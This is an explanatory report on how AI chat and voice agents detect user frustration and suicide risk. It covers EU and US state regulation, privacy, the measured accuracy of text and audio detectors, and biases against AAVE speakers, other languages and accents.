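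OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing more figures. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026, but no count of safety alerts, false alarms or reviewed conversations. A rough calculation suggests that reviewers see only a small share of the conversations that involve suicide risk. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, and OpenAI estimates that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be at least 1.5 million people a week. Reviewing one conversation per person, at ten minutes each, would take more than 6,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either few of these people have a linked parent or contact, or the detector passes on only a fraction of their conversations, and probably both.

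### The EU's line between voice and text

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a system that infers a caller's emotions from the sound of their voice is an emotion recognition system, but one that infers them only from the wording of a chat message is not. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face.

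Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), inferring emotion from written text doesn't count as emotion recognition, but inferring it from the way someone types does. A trigger that analysed only the words of a customer's message, such as "No. Where is it.", would therefore fall outside the emotion rules, but one that also timed the customer's keystrokes would be covered. A phone agent that analysed only a transcript of the call would probably fall outside them too. The guidelines aren't binding, so the courts could draw the line elsewhere.

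The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger or impatience in its customers, but may not track its employees' emotions in the same way. This complicates a phone handover, because once a worker joins the call, the software may analyse only the customer's voice. The ban would probably also cover an internal helpdesk that detected frustration in employees' voices, or a spoken tutor that did the same with pupils.

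| What the trigger reads | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Words typed by any user | Outside the emotion recognition rules |
| A customer's voice | Legal, but the company must inform the customer, and the Act classes the system as high-risk |
| A worker's or pupil's voice | Banned since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons |

The duty to inform starts on 2 August 2026. The heavier duties for high-risk systems were due to start the same day, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

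One of the postponed duties would fill the gap in the vendors' documentation by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. From December 2027, businesses buying voice-based triggers should therefore get accuracy figures that buyers of text-based triggers can't demand. This difference is hard to justify scientifically. One reason the Act's preamble gives for the strict rules is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which is as true of writing as of speech.

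Text-based triggers still have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It gives extra protection to health data, which very likely includes a flag marking someone as suicidal.

### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar requirement and makes companies publish their protocol. From July 2027, the California law will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking.

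Neither law requires a company to involve its own staff. A chatbot can comply by showing a crisis line's number, without anyone reading the conversation or alerting a relative, so Trusted Contact goes further than either law requires. Both laws also exempt chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, so neither would require the jacket shop to respond to signs of distress. California's reports will give the public its first regular figures, but a count of referrals can't show how many people the detector missed.

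### Privacy and consent

Users give these systems a lot of personal information, and many don't know that software is also assessing their mood. Claude Code's users learned about the word list from a leak. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that even when such a detector is simple, that doesn't determine how a company will use the result. A signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product without users expecting or agreeing to it. For example, a shop that scores frustration to decide which customers reach a human could later use the score to decide who gets a discount.

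Human review adds a second intrusion, because a stranger may read what the user thought only a machine would see. Such review also happens outside crisis features. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats. Constantin also cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the company that collects the data is responsible for telling users.

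The usual reply is that users can consent. Trusted Contact is the best example, since the user chooses the contact in advance, gets a notice before any review, and can leave at any time. Fin applies the same idea on a smaller scale by offering a human. A customer who declines keeps talking to the agent, so a mistaken offer wastes a few seconds. Asking first therefore protects privacy and reduces the harm from false alarms.

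Consent is a weaker answer for teenagers. A 13-year-old may have little choice about accepting a parent's invitation, and some parents are part of the danger. Common Sense Media's 14-year-old persona lived with an abusive father, and in one test message she warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert in that case could be correct and still do harm. A human reviewer who has read the conversation might notice the danger, which is a good reason to let reviewers see more than a score.

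Consent to a handover also doesn't cover the scoring that comes before it. The jacket customer can turn down a human, but by then the software has already rated every message they sent. For ordinary frustration, a clear notice and a ban on using the scores for anything else would probably meet most of Bogen's objection. A flag for suicide risk needs stricter limits on who can see it and how long the company keeps it, because someone could lose a job or a relationship if it leaked.

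## Frustration detectors tested on real chats and phone calls

Vendors of emotional triggers seldom publish their detectors' accuracy, but researchers have tested similar detectors on real conversations. The scores range from almost useless to fairly good. Much of the difference comes from what the detector takes as input, and some from who decided which users were frustrated.

### How each kind of detector works

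The simplest detector is a keyword list like the one in Claude Code, which flags any message that contains a listed word or phrase.

*Customer Sentiment in Web-Based Service Interactions* (Yom-Tov, Ashtar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early sentiment classifier for customer service chats that uses simple rules. Emotional words have a base score, such as +1 for "pleased" and −2 for "disappointed". An intensifier like "very" shortly before the word moves the score one point further from zero, while a negation moves it two points in the opposite direction, so "not pleased" scores −1. "I am confused" also scores −1, but "Sorry, I am confused" scores 0 because politeness softens the sentence. "Hello???" scores −2. The researchers adapted the word list to customer service, where "promises" tends to appear in complaints and "premium" is usually part of a product's name.

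Human judges agreed with 72% of this software's negative classifications, but the software found only 24% of the negative messages. For example, it would probably give the jacket customer's "No. Where is it." a score of zero.

Many newer sentiment classifiers are small language models that developers train on texts people have labelled as positive or negative. Developers train emotion classifiers the same way, but with a list of emotions as the labels, and then decide which of those emotions to treat as frustration.

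Dialogue-breakdown features measure patterns in the conversation rather than emotion. Software calculates how similar the user's latest message is to their previous one, how similar the agent's last two replies are, and how well the user's message fits the agent's preceding reply. It also records message length and the number of turns. A simple classifier then learns which combinations of these measurements go with frustration. In the jacket chat, the agent's two identical links would stand out.

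A prompted language model receives the conversation and written instructions on what frustration looks like, and answers yes or no. It needs no training for the task.

For phone calls, systems typically run a text detector on a transcript, which omits tone of voice and pauses. An audio model processes the recording itself.

### A week of bookings and call transfers

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared all the text-based types of detector on 555 conversations from one week of their company's system. The system was negotiating an appointment in 270 of them and working out where to transfer the caller in the other 285. Three in-house experts labelled each conversation as frustrated or not. The researchers decided against using hang-ups and requests for an operator as signs of frustration, because frustrated users may stay on the line and users may hang up for other reasons.

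The experts' agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements afterwards, and judging from the published scores, about a third of the conversations ended up labeled "frustrated".

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 1% | 0.01 |
| General emotion classifier, last message | 88% | 4% | 0.07 |
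| Emotion classifier trained on task chats, last message | 45% | 52% | 0.48 |
| Sentiment classifier, last message | 51% | 58% | 0.54 |
| Dialogue-breakdown features | 78% | 46% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o with two worked examples | 92% | 66% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 74% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 with two worked examples | 75% | 96% | 0.84 |

The formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

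F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. The keyword list has 100% precision but only 1% recall, so its F1 is close to zero. A plain average of the two would be about 50%, even though the list finds almost no frustrated users.

The language models were clearly the best, even though they date from 2024. GPT-4o's classifications matched the final labels more closely than the experts had matched each other. Its kappa was roughly 0.7, calculated from the published scores. This may be partly because the experts had already settled the hard cases.

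F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, but a company may care more about one than the other. Without examples in its instructions, GPT-4o missed only 4% of the frustrated users but wrongly flagged 17% of the others. With two examples, it wrongly flagged only 3% but missed a third of the frustrated users. Frustration was also common in the test data, at a third of conversations, because the researchers chose two parts of the service that were especially prone to it. If only 5% of a company's conversations involved a frustrated user and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 23% without examples and 54% with them.

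### Why the whole conversation helps some detectors and hurts others

GPT-4o's average F1 across frustrated and unfrustrated conversations was 0.67 when it received only the user's last message and 0.86 when it received the whole conversation. This makes sense because the system's users said about three words at a time, and an answer like "Tuesday" looks ordinary unless earlier messages show that the user is giving it for the third time.

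For the sentiment classifier, the same change cut the average from 0.65 to 0.34, partly because the classifier scored the system's words along with the user's. Systems that fail tend to apologise, and phrases like "I'm sorry" lower the whole conversation's score, whatever the user has said. With the full text, the classifier caught 92% of the frustrated users, but its precision was 34%, about the same as if it had flagged every user.

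The sentiment and emotion classifiers also missed users who kept repeating a request, while the language models and the breakdown features caught them more often. All the methods had trouble with long negotiations, where repeated refusals often led to false alarms. Someone who turns down four appointments in a row may just have a busy week. The language models also did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which is a problem for a trigger meant to act early.

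Hernandez Caralt and colleagues instructed the language models to look for swearing and hostility, but also for repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long conversations that hadn't completed the user's task. The last three could also set off an outcome-based trigger. The breakdown features, which contain no information about emotion, beat every sentiment and emotion classifier, although the researchers warn that the comparison isn't quite fair because they fitted the breakdown detector to the task and used the others without adapting them. The best "frustration detectors" in this test therefore probably measured failure as much as emotion.

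### One-word answers on the phone

Short replies are hardest to classify when the detector has only a transcript. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) studied a voice agent that makes follow-up calls to eye patients. Across more than 2,000 calls, about 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted emotional speech. Good results on the acted speech therefore don't show that a detector can classify a typical patient's replies.

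The researchers, most of whom work at the London company Ufonia, tested five models on 714 patient turns from 30 calls. Each model judged whether the patient was frustrated in each turn, once from the transcript and once from the audio. Annotators had labelled 39 one-word turns as frustrated. From the transcript, every model flagged the same 3 of these and at most one other.

In one call, a patient answered "No." to a question about pain and didn't sound frustrated. Eighteen turns later, as the agent began to recite a summary, the same patient said "No." again, and the annotators heard frustration. A text detector given only the word can't tell the two apart. Longer answers can have the same problem. A patient asked about a wait of six to eight weeks replied that eight weeks didn't feel long, which reads as mild but sounded frustrated.

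Very short turns were only slightly harder for people than long ones. In the six calls that three annotators labelled, all three agreed on 75.0% of one-word turns and 78.8% of turns with eleven or more words. But the annotators could listen to the surrounding conversation, while the models got one turn at a time. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers repeated the test on those six calls and included what the agent had said just before. Working from the transcript, each model then caught between 3 and 5 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns, up from 2. Adding as many as six of the patient's earlier turns raised overall accuracy by about two points.

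This is consistent with the booking study, in which context helped a great deal. The booking model had both sides of the whole conversation and only had to decide whether the user was frustrated at some point. The phone models never got a full dialogue and had to find the exact turn where the caller was frustrated. A company that only wants to know which calls went badly has the easier task of judging whole conversations.

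### How many turns a reviewer would have to check

Michael and colleagues also looked at which turns a clinic could safely ignore. They counted a turn as confidently cleared if two Gemini 2.5 models both classified it as not frustrated in all three runs. With transcripts, 13.0% of the cleared turns were in fact frustrated, compared with 6.9% with audio. The published counts also show how much work would be left for a clinic that reviewed every turn the models hadn't cleared:

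| | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Turns cleared | 578 | 333 |
| Frustrated turns wrongly cleared | 75 | 23 |
| Turns left to review | 136 | 381 |
| Frustrated turns among those | 65 (48%) | 117 (31%) |

Audio would catch 52 more frustrated turns, but reviewers would have to check 245 more turns to find them, or nearly five for each one. Much of audio's advantage comes from flagging more turns, which lowering the threshold would also do. The two models gained about 3 percentage points from audio in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of frustrated turns caught and the share of other turns correctly left unflagged. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 7.5, so the true gain could be zero.

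The absolute figures don't apply to ordinary calls, because the researchers picked calls likely to contain frustration, using low satisfaction ratings and patients' remarks that they didn't want to talk to an automated clinician. In the first six calls, they balanced the sample so that half of the 150 turns were frustrated. They kept all the usable turns from the other 24 calls, and 11.5% of those were frustrated. In these 24 calls, a clinic would have to review about 7.5 extra turns for each additional frustrated turn that audio caught. Only one annotator labelled them, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed.

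Selection matters less when comparing audio with transcripts, because both came from the same turns. But 12 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns in the first six calls came from one call, so the results for such turns depend heavily on a few patients.

### Why audio didn't always help

Audio's advantage over transcripts depended on the prompt, because the model made little use of vocal cues unless told to. In the main test, the audio prompt told the model to base its answer on tone, pacing, pauses and pitch, while the transcript prompt told it to use the words alone. With these prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns from audio. When the researchers gave both versions the same prompt, which simply asked for the patient's emotional state, it flagged 4 of the 39. The share of cleared turns that were frustrated was then almost the same for audio (12.0%) as for transcripts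 (13.2%).

The 23 hits also came with 77 false alarms on one-word turns, so fewer than one in four of those flags was right.

Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on transcripts, but it did worse with audio than without it, as did two small open models. From audio, it caught only 4 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 9. Google plans to retire the two 2.5 models, so a clinic that uses either one would have to retest its detector after switching. In a few cases, the models got the word itself wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified one frustrated "No." as calm, with the explanation that the patient had said "Hello" in a neutral tone.

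Training a detector on the voice didn't solve the problem either. The researchers used the 30 clinical calls to train a classifier on features from WavLM, a model that converts speech into numerical representations. Its overall balanced accuracy on calls it hadn't trained on was 71.6%, level with the best prompted model, but it flagged none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 added calls. A classifier that used only the number of words in a turn scored 57.3%, where guessing would score 50%, so part of what looks like emotion detection may mostly reflect turn length.

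Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, suggest that audio models usually miss mild frustration when only the voice conveys it. They used synthetic speech to produce 353 spoken tasks in four versions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or mildly frustrated voice. They then told eight audio models to ignore the content and classify only the tone. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. Human listeners were right in 65.3% of their judgments on a sample of the same clips, which is well above chance but not high. Seven of the eight models recognised strong anger performed by actors in at least 73% of clips, so they could process emotion in a voice when it was strong enough.

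The models labelled 40–75% of clips as frustrated when the wording was frustrated and the voice was neutral, even though they were told to ignore the words. Luo and colleagues also examined the internal states of the two open models. A simple classifier could pick the frustrated voice out of a pair 67% and 69% of the time using the part of each model that first processes the sound, but only 61% and 54% of the time at the point where the model produces its answer. Guessing would give 50%. The models therefore register the sound of frustration, but it has little effect on their answers. One of the two was Qwen2.5-Omni, which also did worse with audio than with transcripts on the clinical calls.

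The voices were synthetic, and real callers may sound different. Still, the result is consistent with the clinical test, and it suggests that a voice trigger would mostly detect customers who shout or say outright that they are annoyed.

### Asking users instead of outsiders

In the booking and clinical studies, "frustrated" means that someone else thought the user was frustrated. Saito and colleagues instead used the users' own reports, mainly from 107 English ChatGPT conversations. The detector had to find the messages that came right after a reply the user had marked as dissatisfying.

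The researchers tested four kinds of input: the chatbot's reply alone, the user's next message alone, the two together, and the user's next message together with their previous one. They scored each detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the base rate in the English data.

| Input | Small trained classifier | GPT-5.1 without examples | Anomaly detector |
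|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| User's message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Reply and message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| Previous and current message | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

The anomaly detector looks for messages that are unusual compared with the most similar ones in the data. It did much better when it also had the user's previous message, which makes a sudden "SHORTER" stand out. But it missed a dissatisfied user who asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more", because the two requests were alike. Adding the previous message didn't help in much smaller sets of Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations.

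GPT-5.1 was worse at detecting frustration when it was given the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message. In one false alarm, a user who was discussing a search function with the chatbot pasted in the next line of code, and the change of subject may have looked like displeasure. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers, which puts it at a disadvantage on a measure based on ranking messages by how likely they are to show frustration.

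No method scored above about 33%, which is better than guessing but far too low for transferring people automatically. The small classifier also did almost as well from the chatbot's reply alone as from the user's reaction to it. This weakens the case for emotional triggers, because a check on the reply could run before the user gets annoyed. The evidence is thin, however, because scores varied by several points between random splits of the data, and messages from one conversation could end up in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated the trained classifier's score.

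The test also left out users who gave up. In 50 of the 157 English conversations, the user wrote nothing after the dissatisfying reply, so the researchers had to drop those conversations. A detector that relies on the user's next message would miss all of these users.

### How far outsiders and users disagree

Other studies have directly compared people's labels of their own emotions with outsiders' labels. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people played customers in chats with what they thought was a bot. A human operator actually wrote the replies and deliberately gave bad service in some chats. Each participant then labelled their own emotions in one conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages.

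The outsiders agreed with each other fairly well (0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but their average agreement with the participants was only 0.21. High agreement between annotators therefore doesn't show that their labels match what the user felt. Annoyance, the most important emotion for a customer service trigger to catch early, was especially difficult. The outsiders agreed less with each other about annoyance (a kappa of 0.32) than about anger (0.55). The messages that participants marked as annoyed overlapped almost as much with those the outsiders marked as neutral (11.7%) as with those they marked as annoyed (15.4%).

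Language models have the same difficulty, though perhaps to a lesser degree. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Outside annotators matched these labels with an average F1 of 0.28, or 0.32 if they shared the poster's age group, gender and race. Language models from 2024 scored 0.40. The task was harder than detecting frustration because it had 28 possible labels.

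Voice detectors may also misjudge what speakers feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested speech models trained on outsiders' emotion labels against the speakers' own labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0 for activation, meaning how calm or worked up a speaker is. They scored about 0.3 for how positive or negative the speaker felt, rising to 0.6–0.8 when the subject mattered to the speaker personally. In Luo and colleagues' recordings, frustrated voices differed from neutral ones mainly in activation and hardly sounded more negative. If real callers are similar, a voice detector would depend mainly on activation, which matches speakers' reports of their feelings worst even though it matches listeners' impressions best.

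Self-reports are also imperfect, because people may misremember how they felt and those who agree to label their conversations may not be typical. Labat's participants also had no real parcel or flight at stake. Self-reports are still the better measure for a company that wants to know whether its customers are unhappy, while outsiders' labels are better for estimating what a human supervisor would have noticed. GPT-4o's 96% recall in the booking study is a strong result by that second standard, but it doesn't mean that the model found 96% of the users who felt frustrated.

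### From a correct detection to a useful one

All of these studies tested their detectors on stored conversations. Nobody transferred a caller to a person because of a detector's output, so the studies did not test whether escalating would have helped. The booking company's language models used complete transcripts, and by the end of a conversation the user may already have hung up.

The few results on timing aren't encouraging. Michael and colleagues looked at the first frustrated turn in each of their six fully annotated calls, when stepping in would have been most useful. The two Gemini 2.5 models caught only two of the six from transcripts, both in calls where the patients put their frustration into words, for example by telling the agent it had misunderstood. From audio, one model caught four and the other three.

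Yom-Tov and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 286,671 chats between customers and human workers at a telecoms company. They divided each chat into ten parts and used the sentiment in each part to predict whether the customer would later say the problem had been solved. The prediction was right in 77.4% of cases, but it relied mostly on the last two parts and hardly at all on the first two. Customers tended to start out negative because they had a problem, whether or not the worker later solved it. Sentiment is therefore a poor way to decide early in a chat who needs help, though it is decent for grading finished chats.

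Even a correct, early detection may not justify a handover. The patient who said "No." during the summary may have wanted the call to end, and a second call from a nurse could have made things worse. Another patient with the same frustration score may have been holding back a symptom because the agent kept interrupting. To tell such cases apart, annotators would have to judge whether each conversation needed a person to step in.

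A company could measure the benefit by transferring a random half of the flagged conversations to a human, leaving the rest with the agent, and comparing how many problems were solved. It would also have to transfer some conversations that the detector hadn't flagged, because a human might help those users just as much.

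## Audits of error across dialects, languages and cultures

A detector's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups of users. If the software mistakes one group's ordinary way of writing for anger, that group gets most of the false alarms, while users whose expressions of distress it misses get less help. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, mostly on social media posts.

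### Anger in African American Vernacular English

The most detailed audit concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has its own grammar and vocabulary. Speakers may use "be" for something habitual, as in "I be out every Friday", or leave out "is", as in "She a nurse". In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and tested how well emotion detectors handled those with many AAVE features.

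Many Black Americans don't use AAVE and some other people do, so the researchers measured the dialect in each tweet instead of guessing the writer's race. Software looked for 15 features, such as "ain't" or "done" before a past-tense verb ("she done left already"). It scaled each feature's score from 0 to 1 and averaged them to get what the researchers call dialect density. This seems to work as a rough proxy, since density had a correlation of 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood the tweet came from.

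To test the software's accuracy, the researchers drew 875 tweets, about half of them AAVE-heavy, with a density of at least 0.07. Three African American AAVE speakers and nine annotators who don't speak AAVE labeled the emotions in the tweets. The researchers used everyone's labels except on the AAVE-heavy tweets, where they used only the AAVE speakers' labels because the other annotators might make the same mistakes as the software.

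SpanEmo, a detector that social scientists often use, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English, the variety most common in US media, and in 60% of the non-angry tweets heavy in AAVE. Language models made fewer mistakes, but the gap between the dialects was proportionally at least as wide. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 12% of all non-angry tweets, compared with 37% for SpanEmo, yet its rate was 2.8 times as high on AAVE-heavy tweets as on the rest. Llama 3.1 and a small DeepSeek model agreed with the annotators so poorly that their results are of little use for comparing dialects.

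Much of the gap seems to come from words that look hostile out of context. In AAVE, "his ass" can mean "him", "random-ass" is an intensifier, and speakers use a reclaimed form of the n-word among friends. Dorn and colleagues used regressions to measure how strongly each feature was associated with the emotion labels. For the reclaimed slur, the average coefficient was 0.17 for AAVE-speaking annotators, 0.20 for the detectors and 0.29 for the other annotators. A human reviewer who doesn't know the dialect might therefore agree with a false alarm.

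The researchers also ran several detectors on the full set of tweets. The detectors found more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (r = 0.27) and less in those with a larger share of white residents (r = −0.51). If somebody acted on these scores, messages from neighbourhoods with more African American residents would tend to set off more alerts. The correlations alone don't measure error, because nobody labelled the full set and people in some neighbourhoods may really have written angrier tweets.

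The audit has serious limits. Three people can't represent all AAVE speakers, and about a quarter of the AAVE-heavy tweets had only one annotator. The researchers also counted an emotion as present when SpanEmo scored it as low as 0.05. A company would probably set a higher threshold, which would lower both the 25% and the 60%. The low threshold can't explain GPT-4o-mini's gap, though, because that model returned labels instead of scores.

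### What the two rates would do to a shop's alerts

Suppose that 5% of a shop's chats need a human and that its emotional trigger catches 60% of those, whatever the dialect. With SpanEmo's two false positive rates, 1,000 chats in each dialect would turn out like this:

| | General American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that need a human | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by the trigger | 30 | 30 |
| False alerts | 238 | 570 |
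| Precision | 11% | 5% |

Workers would open about 9 General American chats or 20 AAVE chats for each one that needed them. If alerts broke even at a precision of 10%, the trigger would barely cover its cost on General American chats and would lose money on AAVE chats.

An unnecessary offer of human help does little harm to an AAVE speaker. The harm is greater if the worker joins expecting an angry customer, or if reviewers learn that alerts about certain customers are usually false and start answering those alerts late.

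This is only an illustration, because error rates from tweets may not transfer to customer service, which Dorn and colleagues did not audit. People write to companies differently from how they write to friends, and the features that caused many of the errors, such as the reclaimed slur, are probably rarer in service conversations.

An earlier audit gives this caution some support. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested three sentiment tools and three toxicity tools, which score how rude or disrespectful a text is, on tweets, YouTube film reviews and two collections of spoken interviews. In most settings, African American expressions made the scores worse even after the researchers controlled for grammar and subject matter. The bias was weaker in the interviews than online, but still present.

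Spelling alone could change a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity tool Detoxify gave "I can't forget you" 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.76. The sentiment tool Flair handled that pair well, but its score fell from 0.98 to −0.73 (on a scale from −1 to 1) when a harmless sentence about friends on a porch used AAVE spellings and the reclaimed slur. VADER, which relies on a word list, scored both versions of each sentence the same. Tools with the same purpose can differ a lot, so a shop would have to label a sample of its own chats to find out how its detector behaves.

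### Distress that goes undetected

Detectors also miss negative emotions in AAVE. In the tweet audit, SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in AAVE-heavy tweets as in the others. For the other three reasonably accurate detectors, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.5. A detector can therefore find too much anger and too little sadness in the same group's writing. A service that used such a detector to sort alerts might mistake a sad customer's swearing for anger and send them to the refunds desk.

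The best-known evidence on missed cases concerns depression. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 Black and white Americans, matched by age and gender. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and shared their Facebook posts. The researchers trained models to predict the scores from the posts.

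The best model's predictions correlated with participants' actual depression scores at 0.39 for white participants but only 0.13 for Black participants. One reason is that the usual warning signs didn't apply to Black participants. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more, and wrote more about feeling worthless or like an outsider, while Black participants used this language about equally often at every level of depression.

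Suppose a clinic calls to offer help to the tenth of people in each group with the highest predicted scores. By a rough calculation from those correlations, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the clinic would reach about 26% of the most depressed tenth of white people but only about 15% of the most depressed tenth of Black people. Calling people at random would reach 10% in each group.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in signs the study didn't measure, such as tone of voice. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (2024), the business researcher Julian De Freitas says he thinks the setting matters more, because Facebook posts are public and people who face prejudice have good reason to keep mental illness out of them. They may be more open in private, including with a chatbot, and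 newer language models may be better at interpreting what they write.

Both explanations fit the data, and they lead to different predictions for chat agents. If De Freitas is right, a crisis detector in a private chat might do much better than the Facebook models did. This needs testing, however, because De Freitas also reports that many apps respond better to explicit statements such as "I want to cut myself" than to vague ones such as "I just want to suffer".

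Under-detection is also harder to notice than over-detection. A customer can complain about an unnecessary alert, but a user the detector missed has no way of knowing that others in the same state reached a human. The same problem can affect whole communities. According to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, public health officials have been testing similar programs as an early warning of rising depression. If the programs miss most of the depression among Black residents, officials may send extra counsellors elsewhere.

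### Written emotion in other languages

The differences between languages are even larger. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) had fluent speakers label the emotions in nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages and tested five open language models. The highest average F1 score from any model was about 80 out of 100 in Hindi, 73 in Latin American Spanish and 66 in English, but 33 in Swahili, 27 in Yoruba and 20 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

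These scores aren't directly comparable because the texts differ. The Hindi sentences were mostly written for the project and usually expressed a single emotion, while the Yoruba ones came from news reports. Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa allow a fairer comparison, because the Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones. The best score was 40 in Portuguese and 20 in Emakhuwa, which suggests that the language itself accounts for a large part of the gap.

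*Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* found that language models scored below 50% in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, four languages of Ethiopia and its neighbours, and frequently answered "no emotion". An emotional trigger built on such a model would rarely raise an alert for speakers of these languages, and a dashboard based on it would understate their distress.

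Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna, on ten sets of social media posts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Scores depended more on the kind of text than on the language. GPT-6 Luna had an F1 of 0.85 on one German set and 0.50 on another, partly because the harder set had almost no examples of fear. Its English scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Writing the leading models' instructions in the language of the post instead of Italian changed their average scores by less than one point.

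A shop that serves customers in widely spoken European languages can probably use one current model for all of them if it tests the model on its own chats. Piccolo and colleagues tested no African or Asian languages, so there is no similar evidence for Yoruba or Emakhuwa.

Crisis detection may be especially sensitive to language. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) broke down the gap between languages in models' emotional skills, and crisis recognition was among the skills most closely tied to the size of the overall gap. A good score on everyday emotions in a new language is therefore not enough evidence that a crisis trigger will work in that language.

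### Voices in other languages and accents

Voice emotion detectors lose a lot of accuracy when the language changes. Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, trained models to sort recordings into angry, happy, sad and neutral, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They gave the same task to six Chinese and six German listeners who didn't know each other's language.

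| | Own language | The other language |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Chinese | 91.4% | 62.8% |
| Model trained on German | 98.9% | 52.2% |
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | 91.7% | 82.6% |

The models were more accurate than the listeners in the language they were trained on and less accurate in the other. The German-trained model also confused anger with happiness more often than the listeners did. On a phone line, this error could send a happy customer to the complaints team.

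The high scores probably make the models look better than they are. All the German recordings came from one professional actor, so a model could learn how that particular actor sounds when angry. The English recordings were improvised conversations, which are closer to real calls. Even after training on English, the models got at most 68% of them right.

Accents cause an additional problem for phone triggers that work from a transcript. *CO-VADA* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in voice emotion models, lists earlier findings that speech recognition makes more errors with Scottish English, non-American accents and African American English. These are errors in the words, not the emotions, but a text detector has only the words to work from. If the software transcribes "I've asked you twice" as "I've asked you nice", the detector loses the evidence that the caller is annoyed.

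### Display rules and local expressions of distress

Some of these gaps would remain even if software understood every word, because cultures differ in how much emotion people show and to whom. Psychologists call these norms display rules. A British customer who writes that a delay is "not ideal" may be furious. A Japanese customer may turn down a proposal by saying it is "a little difficult". Someone who shares the customer's norms would recognize the displeasure in both cases, but a sentiment score would be close to neutral.

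Norms can also make speech sound harsher than it is. Dorn and colleagues describe a practice in some African American communities of adding colourful words to make a sentence more entertaining, so that "Get out of bed" becomes "Get your lazy behind out of bed". "You're a fool" can be friendly banter. A detector that takes such wording literally would overestimate the speaker's displeasure, the opposite of its error with the British complaint.

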